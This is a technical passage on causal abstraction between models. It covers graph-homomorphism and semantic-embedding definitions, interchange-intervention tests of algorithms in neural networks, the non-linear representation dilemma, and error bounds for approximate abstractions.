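The modeller chooses the kernel to describe how interventions actually happen. In one of Rischel and Weichwald's examples, people change their total cholesterol only by following a few diets with similar effects on its two components, so the kernel needs to cover only those diets. In another, the high-level intervention sets the temperature of a room. In principle, one could do this by giving a single molecule an extremely high speed, but a realistic kernel gives that method no weight.

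The table below compares the conditions on the voting model. In the last two rows, the advertisement raises voter 1's probability of voting yes from 0.3 to 0.6 but leaves voter 2's at 0.3. Given exactly one yes vote, the chance that it came from voter 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.42/0.54 ≈ 0.78.

| the advertisement affects | later variables | τ, low to high | ε, high to low, for each mechanism | both maps |
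|---|---|---|---|---|
| both voters equally | Y depends on T | holds | holds | holds |
| both voters equally | Y = X₁ | fails | holds | holds if ε chooses each voter with probability 1/2 |
| both voters equally | Y = X₁ and Z = X₁ | fails | holds, but the joint distribution is wrong | fails |
| only voter 1 | Y depends on T | holds | fails | holds |
| only voter 1 | Y = X₁ | fails | fails | fails |

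A match that depends on the kernel holds only for interventions that follow the kernel. In the second row, the high-level model gives a probability of 1/2 for a poster when someone sets T to 1. This is wrong for a campaigner who always persuades only voter 2.

### Otsuka and Saigo's graph maps

Definitions also differ in the direction of the map between diagrams. In both Lorenz and Tull's definition and Englberger and Dhami's, a functor sends high-level diagrams to low-level ones. *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (Otsuka and Saigo, 2022) uses a functor from low-level diagrams to high-level ones.

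Their aim is a formal criterion for when two models with different variables or graphs describe the same physical system. They object that earlier definitions depend on a chosen set of interventions and ignore the shape of the graph. They start from the premise that two models of one system must at least contain the same cause-effect relationships. They therefore require a graph homomorphism φ, which sends each low-level variable to a high-level one and each arrow X → Y to an arrow φ(X) → φ(Y). This induces a functor Φ between the diagrams. The high-level model is a Φ-abstraction of the low-level model if there is a natural transformation α from the low-level model to the high-level model applied after Φ. For an arrow f from X to Y, where Y has no other parents, this means

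α_Y ∘ F_L(f) = F_H(Φ(f)) ∘ α_X.

Otsuka and Saigo prove that intervening on a high-level variable then corresponds to intervening on all the low-level variables that φ sends to it. They also define a stricter relation, Φ-equivalence, in which every translation is invertible. A stochastic matrix has a stochastic inverse only if it is a permutation matrix, so in Φ-equivalent models the values of corresponding variables differ only in their names.

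In a Φ-abstraction, each low-level variable has its own translation, even when φ sends several of them to the same high-level variable. This rules out the voting example. Suppose φ sends both votes to T and the advertisement stays the same. Let u₀ and u₁ be the distributions of T that the translation assigns to X₁ = 0 and X₁ = 1. They must satisfy

0.7 u₀ + 0.3 u₁ = (0.49, 0.42, 0.09)
0.4 u₀ + 0.6 u₁ = (0.16, 0.48, 0.36).

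The only solution has u₀ = (0.82, 0.36, −0.18), which contains a negative probability. One person's vote does not contain enough information to generate the total.

Otsuka and Saigo's main example has a similar structure. Diet influences two types of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which both influence heart disease, and the high-level model merges them into total cholesterol. Their translation takes the LDL and HDL levels as a pair and merges three of the four combinations. They show that this works exactly when those three have the same effect on heart disease. Fitting the example to the definition requires treating the pair as a single low-level variable.

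The translations α may be random, which also allows some degenerate abstractions. For an arrow from X to Y, one can let α_X be the mechanism from X to Y and use α_Y as the high-level mechanism. Both sides of the equation are then the same product for any model. In the voting example, this would "translate" the advertisement into a random vote. Otsuka and Saigo note this case and call it trivial.

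Englberger and Dhami object that graph homomorphisms exclude two ordinary simplifications of a chain A → B → C:

- **Merging the chain into one node.** Each of A, B and C would need its own translation into a value of the whole triple. Generating the triple from A would have to give the same result as generating B from A and then the triple from B, but B may not contain enough information to recover A. In fact, the merge fails even earlier under Otsuka and Saigo's definition, because the arrow A → B would have to become an arrow from the merged node to itself, which an acyclic graph cannot contain.
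- **Dropping the middle node.** The homomorphism has to send B to either A or C. If it sends B to A, the arrow A → B becomes an arrow from A to itself. If it sends B to C, the same happens to B → C.

These objections are decisive if one wants a general definition of abstraction. They matter less for deciding whether two models contain the same causal relationships, since both simplifications remove arrows. Lorenz and Tull likewise consider the definition most suitable for "equivalent" models. However, Otsuka and Saigo intend their definition for wider use, and their informal overview, *The process theory of causality* (2022), also presents the approach as a way to map detailed models to abstract ones.

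### The semantic embedding principle

Another line of research begins with Rischel's 2020 master's thesis, *The Category Theory of Causal Models*, which describes a category whose objects are causal models and whose morphisms are transformations between them. The thesis also introduces the α-abstraction, which selects the relevant low-level variables, assigns each to a high-level variable, and translates their values with surjective functions. The definition doesn't require the models to agree under interventions, so one has to add this as a separate condition.

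D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, try to learn such a translation from data. They assume that the causal graphs and mechanisms are unknown, that no interventional data are available, and that the samples from the two levels are not paired. The only prior knowledge is partial information about which low-level variables belong to which high-level variable.

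Without a graph, there is no free Markov category to use as the source, so D'Acunto and colleagues use a category with just two objects and an arrow between them. A causal model is a functor that sends the first object to the noise variables and their distribution, the second to the model's variables and their distribution, and the arrow to the function that computes the variables from the noise. For example, if x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = c·x₁ + z₂, the arrow goes to the function that sends (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, c·z₁ + z₂). An abstraction is a natural transformation from the low-level functor to the high-level one. It translates both the noise and the variables, and translating the noise and then computing the high-level variables must give the same result as computing the low-level variables and then translating them.

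The semantic embedding principle requires the translation of the variables to have a right inverse. This is a map β from high-level values to low-level ones such that applying β and then the translation returns the original value. The aim is to preserve all high-level information. Applying the translation first and then β may lose information, as expected of an abstraction. Unlike ε, the map β is a function, so it assigns one low-level value to each high-level value and need not reproduce the low-level distribution.

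For finite sets, every surjective function has a right inverse, so the principle requires nothing beyond surjectivity. It is more restrictive in the linear case, where D'Acunto and colleagues write the translation as a matrix Vᵀ and use its transpose V as the right inverse. This requires VᵀV = I, where I is the identity matrix. The matrices V that satisfy this equation form a curved space called the Stiefel manifold, which the learning algorithms search.

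For a single high-level variable, the equation means that the squared weights add up to 1. The plain sum of two variables has weights (1, 1), so it doesn't satisfy the equation, but the sum divided by √2 does. The restriction also limits the variance of the high-level variable. If two independent low-level variables have variances 1 and 4, their plain sum has variance 5, but any allowed combination has a variance between 1 and 4.

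D'Acunto and colleagues assume Gaussian variables with mean zero and choose V so that the translated low-level distribution matches the high-level one. Several matrices can fit equally well. In the example with variances 1 and 4, a high-level variance of 2 requires squared weights of 2/3 and 1/3, but each weight can be positive or negative.

### Learning experiments

D'Acunto and colleagues tested three algorithms on synthetic data. LinSEPAL-ADMM and LinSEPAL-PG penalise weights that conflict with the prior knowledge. CLinSEPAL requires each low-level variable to belong to exactly one high-level variable.

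In the first set of experiments, the algorithms were given the correct grouping of 12 low-level variables into 2, 4 or 6 high-level ones. For each size, 30 true abstractions were generated, and each algorithm was run from 50 starting points, keeping the best fit. All three algorithms matched the high-level distributions well. They also returned the correct groups, but this is weak evidence because the groups were part of the input. The learned weights were far from the true ones with 2 high-level variables and came closer, ignoring differences in sign, as the number of high-level variables increased.

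Counting unknowns and equations suggests why. When the groups are known, ℓ low-level and h high-level variables leave ℓ − h free weights, and matching the covariances gives h(h + 1)/2 equations.

| high-level variables | free weights | equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 21 |

With 2 high-level variables, many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly.

The second set of experiments used 4 low-level and 2 high-level variables, and hid the correct assignment for 25%, 50% or 75% of the variables. It again used 30 true abstractions, with 30 starting points each. All three algorithms did well with 25% hidden. With 50% hidden, fewer than 90% of LinSEPAL-PG's results were valid groupings, a rate the authors considered unreliable. Only CLinSEPAL consistently returned valid groupings, and it still matched the distributions with 75% hidden, although its weights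 were slightly further from the true ones.

Another experiment tested CLinSEPAL on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, with 45 regions from one person's left hemisphere as the low-level variables. The high-level data were generated by applying a chosen matrix to the low-level data, so the experiment tests whether the algorithm can recover a known answer. It doesn't show that coarse brain regions form a causal abstraction of finer ones. CLinSEPAL recovered the matrix for 14 larger regions when given the grouping. For 8 functional networks with an uncertain grouping, it found the correct structure when the uncertainty was low, but made some mistakes when it was medium or high.

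None of these experiments tests the effect of an intervention. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may fit observational data perfectly without finding the true abstraction, and agreement under interventions is guaranteed only if it finds the true one.

### Choosing a direction

| purpose | suitable map | what to check |
|---|---|---|
| predict the effects of interventions, whichever of the merged values they produce | low to high | merged values have the same effects |
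| summarise how a variable responds to its causes | high to low | relative probabilities within each merged group do not depend on the causes |
| predict interventions that people carry out by a known procedure | both | the kernel describes the procedure, and the results match for all high-level variables jointly |
| decide whether two models contain the same causal relationships | low to high, with a graph homomorphism | every arrow has a counterpart |
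| learn a translation from observational data | low to high, with a right inverse | the data determine the weights, and separate experiments confirm the predicted effects |

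## Checking an abstraction of a trained neural network

Anyone who has a trained neural network can read all of its weights and set any internal value exactly. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, nobody can do this with an economy or a brain. But a long list of weights explains little to a person, so researchers propose a short algorithm that the network might be carrying out and use causal abstraction to test the proposal.

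### The network as an open model

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit after the input layer multiplies the values of earlier units by fixed weights, adds the results, and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is an open causal model with one variable per unit. The input variables have no mechanisms, and the mechanism of every other variable is a deterministic function.

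Lorenz and Tull build on 2024 work by Tull and colleagues on compositional interpretability, which describes many kinds of AI model as functors from a diagram of components to the processes those components carry out. Such a description helps people most when the individual components mean something to them. Lorenz and Tull note that any network formally defines a causal model, whether or not its variables are interesting. In a test of abstraction, the interesting variables come from the algorithm.

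### Swapping values between inputs

The test proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the network as an open model.
2. Write the algorithm as a second open model with the same inputs and outputs.
3. Assign a set of hidden units to each internal variable of the algorithm.
4. Choose a base input and a source input. Run the network on the source input and record the values of the assigned units.
5. Run the network on the base input, but force those units to take the recorded values.
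6. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and compare the outputs.
7. Repeat with other inputs and other variables.

Steps 4 and 5 are an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then adds c. On the base input (1, 3, 5), the output is normally 9. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Replacing S in the base run with its source value gives 9 + 5 = 14.

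```
          Y
          |
         [+]
         | |
     +---+ |
     |     |
     S     |
     |     |
    [+]    |
    | |    |
    4 5    5
  source  base
```

The other three input numbers are discarded, because S does not depend on the source's 6, and the base's 1 and 3 affect only S.

A different algorithm first computes b + c and then adds a. Both algorithms give the same sums on ordinary inputs, but they predict different results for the swap.

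| what the swapped units carry | output after the swap |
|---|---|
| nothing that affects the output | 9 |
| c | 10 |
| b + c | 12 |
| a + b | 14 |
| a + b + c | 15 |

The test can be run without knowing how the units encode S. If they store twice the sum and the next layer halves it, the output is still 14. To construct the translation τ afterwards, Geiger and colleagues match the unit values for each input with the algorithm's value on that input. This fails if two inputs produce the same unit values but different values of S. For example, a unit that stores only a has the same value on (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 5), but S is 4 for the first input and 5 for the second.

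Swaps can refute an algorithm that gives the right answer on every ordinary input. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers x₁ and x₂. It has three hidden units, and its output is half their sum:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

They simplify the network by removing y₃, merging y₁ and y₂ into one variable, and reducing that variable to a single bit meant to record whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The resulting algorithm outputs x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ if it is 0. They present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network.

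However, it fails when we swap in hidden values from another input. The input (5, 2) gives y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 0. If we put these values into a run on (1, 2), the network outputs (3 + 0 + 3)/2 = 3, but the algorithm receives a bit of 1 and outputs x₁ = 1. The mistake is in the last step, which merges values of y₁ and y₂ that have different effects. If the algorithm instead keeps the gap D = y₁ + y₂ and outputs (x₁ + x₂ + D)/2, it also gives 3, and it matches the network for all forced values of y₁ and y₂. The hidden units encode how far apart the numbers are, and the output doesn't depend on which is larger.

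### Interchange abstraction

Lorenz and Tull use the test to define an interchange abstraction. For disjoint sets S₁, …, Sₙ of non-input variables, the interchange query Inc(S₁, …, Sₙ) takes one base input and n source inputs. It runs the model on the base input, with the variables in each Sᵢ set to the values they take on the i-th source input. An alignment is an interchange abstraction if its sets of low-level variables are disjoint and the consistency equation holds for every such query. With no swaps, the equation requires the two models to agree on every input.

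This relation is weaker than constructive abstraction, which requires agreement for every value the aligned units could be set to. Lorenz and Tull show that an interchange abstraction is a constructive abstraction restricted to the values the low-level model itself produces. A network with real-valued units typically produces only a tiny fraction of the possible values.

A network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand illustrates the difference. Its input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. The algorithm records whether each pair matches in two internal variables, Y₁ and Y₂, then checks whether Y₁ equals Y₂.

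The network encodes each shape as two numbers. Four units in the first hidden layer compute the parts of the distance p between the first two shapes, and four more do the same for the distance q between the last two. The later layers compute the score

|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q),

where ε is a small positive number. If exactly one distance is zero, the score is ε times the other distance, which is positive. If both are zero, the score is zero, and for distances between actual shapes it is negative. The sign therefore separates the two answers. Swapping the first four units between inputs has the same effect as swapping Y₁, and likewise for the last four units and Y₂.

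Now let ε be 0.01 and force p to be 0.004, a distance that no pair of shapes has.

| p | q | score | what the sign implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1.3 | about 0.005 | the first pair matches, since the second does not |
| 0.004 | 0 | 0.00004 | the first pair does not match, since the second does |

No translation can assign a single value of Y₁ to p = 0.004, so the algorithm is an interchange abstraction of the network but not a constructive one. Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving τ undefined for values that no input produces, whereas Lorenz and Tull require τ to be defined everywhere.

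Interchange interventions can still put a network into states that no ordinary input produces, because Y₁ and Y₂ may come from different source runs. Geiger and colleagues also define a recursive version, in which a source run can contain swaps. This version reaches more states, but every forced value still comes from some run of the network.

### Concepts spread over several units

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own units. Trained networks often spread a concept over many units that also carry other concepts. Suppose a layer has two units,

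u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2,

and the network outputs 10a + b. We want to replace a with its value from another input and leave b alone. Swapping either unit changes both. We first have to change coordinates to a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, then swap a, then change back.

| | √2·u | √2·v | a | b | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base input | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 31 |
| source input | 12 | −2 | 5 | 7 | 57 |
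| base with u swapped | 12 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 75 |
| base with a swapped | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 51 |

Swapping u produces values of a and b that occur in neither run. Swapping a gives 51, the result that an algorithm with separate variables for a and b predicts.

After we set a to 5, u equals (5 + b)/√2, which still varies with b, so this edit is not a do-intervention on the units. The new mechanism for u depends on the old mechanisms for both u and v. Geiger and colleagues call an edit that turns old mechanisms into new ones an interventional. Interventionals can behave in complicated ways, but those that come from an invertible change of coordinates behave like do-interventions on the new variables. For example, edits to a and b give the same result in either order, and a later edit to a overrides an earlier one.

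Lorenz and Tull formalise the method as a composite of two abstractions. An invertible function ρ first rewrites the network in new coordinates, and an ordinary constructive or interchange abstraction then relates the rewritten model to the algorithm. They require that ρ not mix inputs with other variables and that the rewritten model have no cycles.

The second condition rules out some ways of mixing layers. Let h copy the input x, and let y copy h. If we replace h and y with h + y and h − y, the mechanism for h + y becomes x + h. Since h is half the sum of the two new variables, h + y now depends on itself. Changing coordinates within a single layer never causes this problem.

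### Strong and lax functors

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* describes the same situation by relaxing the definition of a functor. Under a strict functor, the joint values of two variables are exactly the pairs of their separate values. Englberger and Dhami consider two concepts stored along perpendicular directions that do not line up with the units. An invertible map then relates the pairs of concept values to the states of the layer, as (a, b) ↦ (u, v) does in our example. A functor with such invertible maps is called strong.

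A layer can also store more concepts than it has dimensions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. With three concepts in two dimensions, the map from triples of concept values to states of the layer can't be both linear and invertible. A lax functor allows maps that are not invertible.

Lorenz and Tull start from a graph whose nodes are the units and derive the graph of concepts from it. In Englberger and Dhami's examples, the concepts are already the nodes, so the functor describes how the layer stores them but does not connect their graph to the network's own graph. A linear change of coordinates preserves the number of dimensions, so only the lax version of the functor allows superposition. Englberger and Dhami introduce the lax version through an example and state their main theorem for strict functors.

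They also claim that these examples refute Beckers and Halpern's conjecture about strong abstractions. The claim doesn't hold up under Beckers and Halpern's own definitions, because a strong abstraction needs an exact low-level match for every high-level do-intervention. Take the one that sets a to 5 and leaves b free:

- Fixing u leaves v free, but then a and b both vary, since their sum is fixed.
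- Fixing v has a similar effect, with their difference fixed.
- Fixing both units determines b as well as a.

No do-intervention on the units corresponds to setting a alone, so the example is not a strong abstraction in the required sense. The example with three concepts in two dimensions also fails, but because the translation must reach every combination of concept values, and no linear map from two dimensions to three can. Lorenz and Tull obtain strong abstractions with spread-out concepts, but their definition allows edits other than do-interventions.

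### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on the states of a layer in another network. Its encoder turns each state into a longer list of features, most of which are zero, and its decoder reconstructs the state from the list. Englberger and Dhami interpret this as a search for a causal abstraction. In their account, the original network is a lax functor, the model with separate features is a strict functor, and the autoencoder provides the translation τ between them.

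This reading conflicts with their own proof that τ must be surjective. An encoder from two dimensions to three features, built from weighted sums and ReLU, is piecewise linear. It divides the plane into finitely many regions and maps each one into a flat piece of at most two dimensions. Finitely many such pieces cannot fill a three-dimensional space, or even its non-negative part, so the encoder is not surjective.

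Suppose the three features are ReLU(w₁·x), ReLU(w₂·x) and ReLU(w₃·x), where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are unit vectors in the plane at 120° to one another. These vectors sum to zero, so the three products do too and can't all be positive. The encoder can therefore produce the list (1, 1, 0) but never (1, 1, 1).

Restricting the high-level model to the lists that the encoder produces makes the functor non-strict, because the joint values of the features are no longer all combinations of their separate values. We then can't set each feature independently. Using the decoder instead reverses the direction of the map. A decoder can reach every state of the layer, but it may send different high-level lists to the same state. For example, a decoder that adds up the three directions, weighted by the features, sends both (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) to the zero state, so forcing all three features on has the same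 effect as forcing them all off.

Englberger and Dhami also describe circuit analysis, which looks for a small part of a network that performs a given task. They treat the task as a model with two nodes, input and output, which is an abstraction of the network. A circuit is also an abstraction of the network, and the task is an abstraction of the circuit.

This captures the idea that a circuit lies between the network and the task, but deleting a node under their rule is different from switching a unit off. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ both depend on the input. Deleting h₂ from the graph absorbs its mechanism into the output's, so the output still equals h₁ + h₂ on every input. If an experimenter instead sets h₂ to zero to test whether h₁ is enough, the output becomes h₁.

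### Experiments with learned alignments

Researchers usually have to find the right coordinates. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other colleagues introduced in 2023, learns them from swaps. The researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable of the algorithm gets. Gradient descent then adjusts the change of coordinates until swaps in the network produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of new swaps for which the outputs match.

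The original method allows only linear changes of coordinates, given by an orthogonal matrix. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two alternatives. One uses individual units without changing coordinates, and the other uses a reversible neural network, which can learn complicated non-linear changes.

They first trained a small three-layer network on a version of the task with two pairs, in which each object is a list of four numbers. The network answered more than 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. They compared it with three algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. One algorithm computes whether each pair matches, and another computes this only for the first pair. With linear maps, these two algorithms matched the network well in early layers but substantially worse in the third. With non-linear maps, both matched it almost perfectly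 in every layer.

The remaining algorithm copies the first object and works out the answer later. Its accuracy stayed near 50% for all three kinds of map, about the same as guessing between two answers. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, because further experiments suggested that the hidden layers contain the first object.

They then tested an untrained network with random weights. The most complex non-linear maps still reached over 80% accuracy in the first layer for the algorithm that computes both matches.

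The other experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, with sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, and the model has to name the one who receives something. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and outputs the other person's name.

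| model | change of coordinates | result of swaps in the middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| all sizes, random weights | non-linear | perfect match |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, fully trained, but unable to do the task | non-linear | partial match, worse than with random weights |
| 410 million parameters, throughout training | non-linear, eight layers | almost perfect at every stage |
| 410 million parameters, throughout training | linear | roughly follows the model's own accuracy, and comes close to perfect only at the end |

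The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, so a perfect match before then can't mean the model was carrying out the algorithm. As training continued, simpler non-linear maps with one or two layers also reached a perfect match.

### Why unrestricted maps match almost anything

Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain these results. If arbitrary invertible changes of coordinates are allowed in each layer, any algorithm for a task matches any network under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

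- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as with finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

In a simplified case with one hidden layer, different inputs produce different hidden states, so we can choose two coordinates that each fully identify the input. The hidden state for input x then has coordinates (x, x). We assign the first coordinate to the algorithm's internal variable. Replacing its value with the one from a different source input x′ gives (x′, x), a pair that no input produces. We can therefore choose this pair to refer to a hidden state that makes the network output what the algorithm predicts.

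In the addition example, the swap gives a pair that combines (4, 5, 6) with (1, 3, 5). We can match the algorithm that first adds a and b by having this pair refer to a hidden state with output 14, or the algorithm that first adds b and c by choosing one with output 12. The same network passes both tests, so passing them is no evidence of how it adds.

The theorem does not apply directly to networks with random weights, because they do not solve the task, so the experiments on those networks go further than the proof. The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

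One reply is therefore to require that the alignment generalise. When the language task used different names for training and testing, the learned map had low accuracy on the new names, which would have exposed the false match. An ordinary held-out test did not expose it, because the maps in the main experiments also worked on new examples with familiar names. The test set therefore has to differ from the training set in a way that matters for the proposed algorithm.

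Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which excludes the construction in the proof. In the experiments with the largest Pythia model, the linear results followed the model's ability much more closely. But restricting the maps in this way assumes that the network stores the relevant concepts linearly, and there is evidence that some networks store some concepts in other ways. Linear maps also sometimes achieved higher accuracy than the network, which suggests that they can learn part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for this model, but say they can't justify the preference formally.

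Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a concept off a network's hidden states. A powerful probe may learn the concept on its own instead of reading it from those states. They have proposed testing how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Applied to alignments, these remedies would at least reveal that a map works equally well on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues do not think the debate about probes ever produced a principled way to choose the right complexity.

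### Whether the categorical definitions help

Lorenz and Tull's conditions allow these trivial matches. A map that acts on each hidden layer separately, however complicated, creates no cycles and leaves the inputs unchanged, so it is a valid change of coordinates under their definition.

Requiring a constructive abstraction after the change of coordinates does not solve the problem either, at least with one hidden layer. Suppose that each output comes from as many hidden states as there are real numbers. We can then pair hidden states with coordinate values so that every combination of coordinates, including those that no input produces, leads to the output the algorithm assigns to it. This pairing could be highly discontinuous, but requiring continuity would not be enough in practice, because the reversible networks in the experiments are continuous.

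One can restrict the definition, for instance by requiring ρ to be a rotation. This restriction is compatible with composition, because composing two rotations gives another rotation. But the categorical framework gives no reason to prefer rotations over other invertible maps, so the choice has to come from a hypothesis about how networks store information.

Requiring mechanisms to match is stricter, but it can rule out good alignments. In the task with two pairs of shapes, the low-level diagram for Y₁ can use only the first two shapes as inputs. In a typical trained network, every unit in the first hidden layer also receives input from the last two shapes, perhaps with tiny weights. Inputs have no boxes that could generate the values of those two shapes, so no suitable diagram exists, even if the tiny weights never change an answer. Englberger and Dhami state that their definition coincides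 with Geiger and colleagues' constructive abstraction, but their definition is stronger because it requires mechanisms to match.

The experiments described here do not use the categorical definitions. Sutter and colleagues use definitions based on those of Beckers, Halpern and Geiger. Englberger and Dhami's paper is purely theoretical. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of their network with the shapes by hand, so the network illustrates the method but is not evidence about what training produces.

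### Networks with random components

Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory. Sutter and colleagues also use deterministic algorithms, and they compare only the network's most probable answer. A swap that lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.51 therefore counts as a match.

Lorenz and Tull's definitions of constructive and interchange abstraction apply in any Markov category, so they cover networks with random units. Suppose the unit that carries a + b in the addition network fails with probability 0.1, and outputs 0 when it fails. Copying its value from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 3, 5) gives 14 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The consistency equation compares whole distributions, so a matching algorithm must fail with the same probability.

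Lorenz and Tull's definition for concepts spread over several units covers only deterministic models. Noise is difficult to handle because changing coordinates can mix the noise of different units. Suppose units u and v have independent noise with variances 1 and 3. In the coordinates a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, each concept has noise of variance 2, but the two noises have correlation −0.5. Separate boxes for a and b would make their noise independent, so the new diagram would need either a hidden common cause or a single box with two outputs.

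## Measuring an abstraction that holds only approximately

The consistency equation either holds or fails. Merging two domestic suppliers violates it whether their failure rates are 0.2 and 0.3 or 0.2 and 0.2001. Estimated rates almost never agree exactly, even if the true rates do. If someone tests 100 components from each of two suppliers and finds rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so the gap could be due to chance. Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly either. We therefore need a way to measure how far apart its two sides are.

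### The error of a merged table

Measuring the gap requires a distance between distributions and a way to combine the distances for different inputs and interventions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event:

tv(p, q) = max_S |p(S) − q(S)| = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|.

*Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (2024), a paper on string diagrams with distances, defines the distance between two channels as the largest distance between their corresponding columns. The error of an abstract Do-query is then the largest error among its concrete versions.

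If the high-level table gives domestic components a failure rate of r, its errors for the two suppliers are |0.2 − r| and |0.3 − r|. The larger of these errors is smallest at r = 0.25, where both are 0.05. The average error also depends on how many of the components come from each supplier. Supplier 1 provides 90% of domestic components under the old contract and 10% under the new one.

| high-level entry | worst-case error | average error, old contract | average error, new contract |
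|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.082 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

An entry of 0.2 fits well under the old contract and poorly under the new one. If we average over the suppliers before measuring the distance, an entry of 0.21 has no error under the old contract, even though it is wrong for both suppliers.

With two outcomes, the best worst-case error is half the gap between the merged columns. With more outcomes, it can be larger. For example, if three suppliers' components always fail, each supplier's in a different way, any two columns are at distance 1. Half the gap is then 1/2, but the best single column gives each type of failure probability 1/3 and has error 2/3.

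Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) developed an earlier account of approximate abstraction that includes probabilistic models. They also treat separately how one causal model approximates another. The two questions are closely related for a single query, because the error is at most ε if and only if some low-level answer within ε of the true one satisfies the consistency equation exactly. In the example, this answer changes both suppliers' rates to 0.25. With several queries, though, the adjusted answers need not all come from one causal model.

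### Errors add along a diagram

Suppose a query f goes from X to Y and a query g from Y to Z, with errors of 0.05 and 0.03. The error of the composite is at most 0.08:

tv(τ_Z ∘ g_L ∘ f_L, g_H ∘ f_H ∘ τ_X)
≤ tv(τ_Z ∘ g_L ∘ f_L, g_H ∘ τ_Y ∘ f_L) + tv(g_H ∘ τ_Y ∘ f_L, g_H ∘ f_H ∘ τ_X)
≤ 0.03 + 0.05.

1. The first inequality is the triangle inequality. A detour through a third channel can't be shorter than the direct distance.
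2. In the first term, both sides run f_L first. This only averages the columns of the square for g, so the distance is still at most 0.03.
3. In the second term, both sides end with g_H. A channel can't increase the distance between two distributions p and q, because

Σ_z |Σ_y g(z | y) · (p(y) − q(y))| ≤ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)| · Σ_z g(z | y) = Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|.

The last equality holds because each column of g sums to 1. A matrix whose columns sum to 2 could double the distance.

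*Metric-enriched categories and approximate Fraïssé limits* (2012) describes the general setting. A metric gives the distance between any two processes with the same inputs and outputs, and composing both with the same process on either side never increases that distance. A diagram is ε-commutative if its two routes differ by at most ε.

Di Giorgio, Sobocinski and Voorneveld (2025), in *Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories*, show that finite stochastic matrices with total variation distance have this property for parallel composition too. When two channels run side by side, the total error is at most the sum of their errors. *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* proves a similar theorem for combinations in which the input determines which channel runs, where the error is the larger of the two channels' errors.

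The bound of 0.08 can be larger than necessary because a noisy channel shrinks earlier errors. Applying g_H multiplies the earlier error by at most c, the largest distance between any two columns of g_H. If g_H is the earlier table from smoking to cancer, its columns differ by 0.2, and the bound falls to 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.04. If g_H is a non-constant function, c = 1 and the bound stays at 0.08.

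### Distances that do not compose

The proof used two properties, and some common measures lack one of them.

| measure | triangle inequality | channels never increase it |
|---|---|---|
| total variation | yes | yes |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | no | yes |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | no | yes |
| square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence | yes | yes |
| Wasserstein distance | yes | no |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) when y follows p. For yes-or-no variables, the divergence is 0.144 from a probability of 0.5 to one of 0.25, and 0.092 from 0.25 to 0.1. The direct divergence from 0.5 to 0.1 is 0.511, more than twice the sum. Converting to total variation, which is at most the square root of half the divergence, still gives a composition bound. For example, a divergence of 0.005 means the total variation distance is at most 0.05.

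The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is the mean of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from their average. It is symmetric and always finite, and its square root satisfies the triangle inequality.

Total variation ignores the size of a numerical mistake. If a network outputs 3 with certainty, an algorithm that outputs 3.001 has the same error as one that outputs 1,000. Wasserstein distance accounts for how far probability has to move, but later boxes can magnify the error. If g_H multiplies its input by 10, an earlier error of 0.05 contributes 0.5 to the total.

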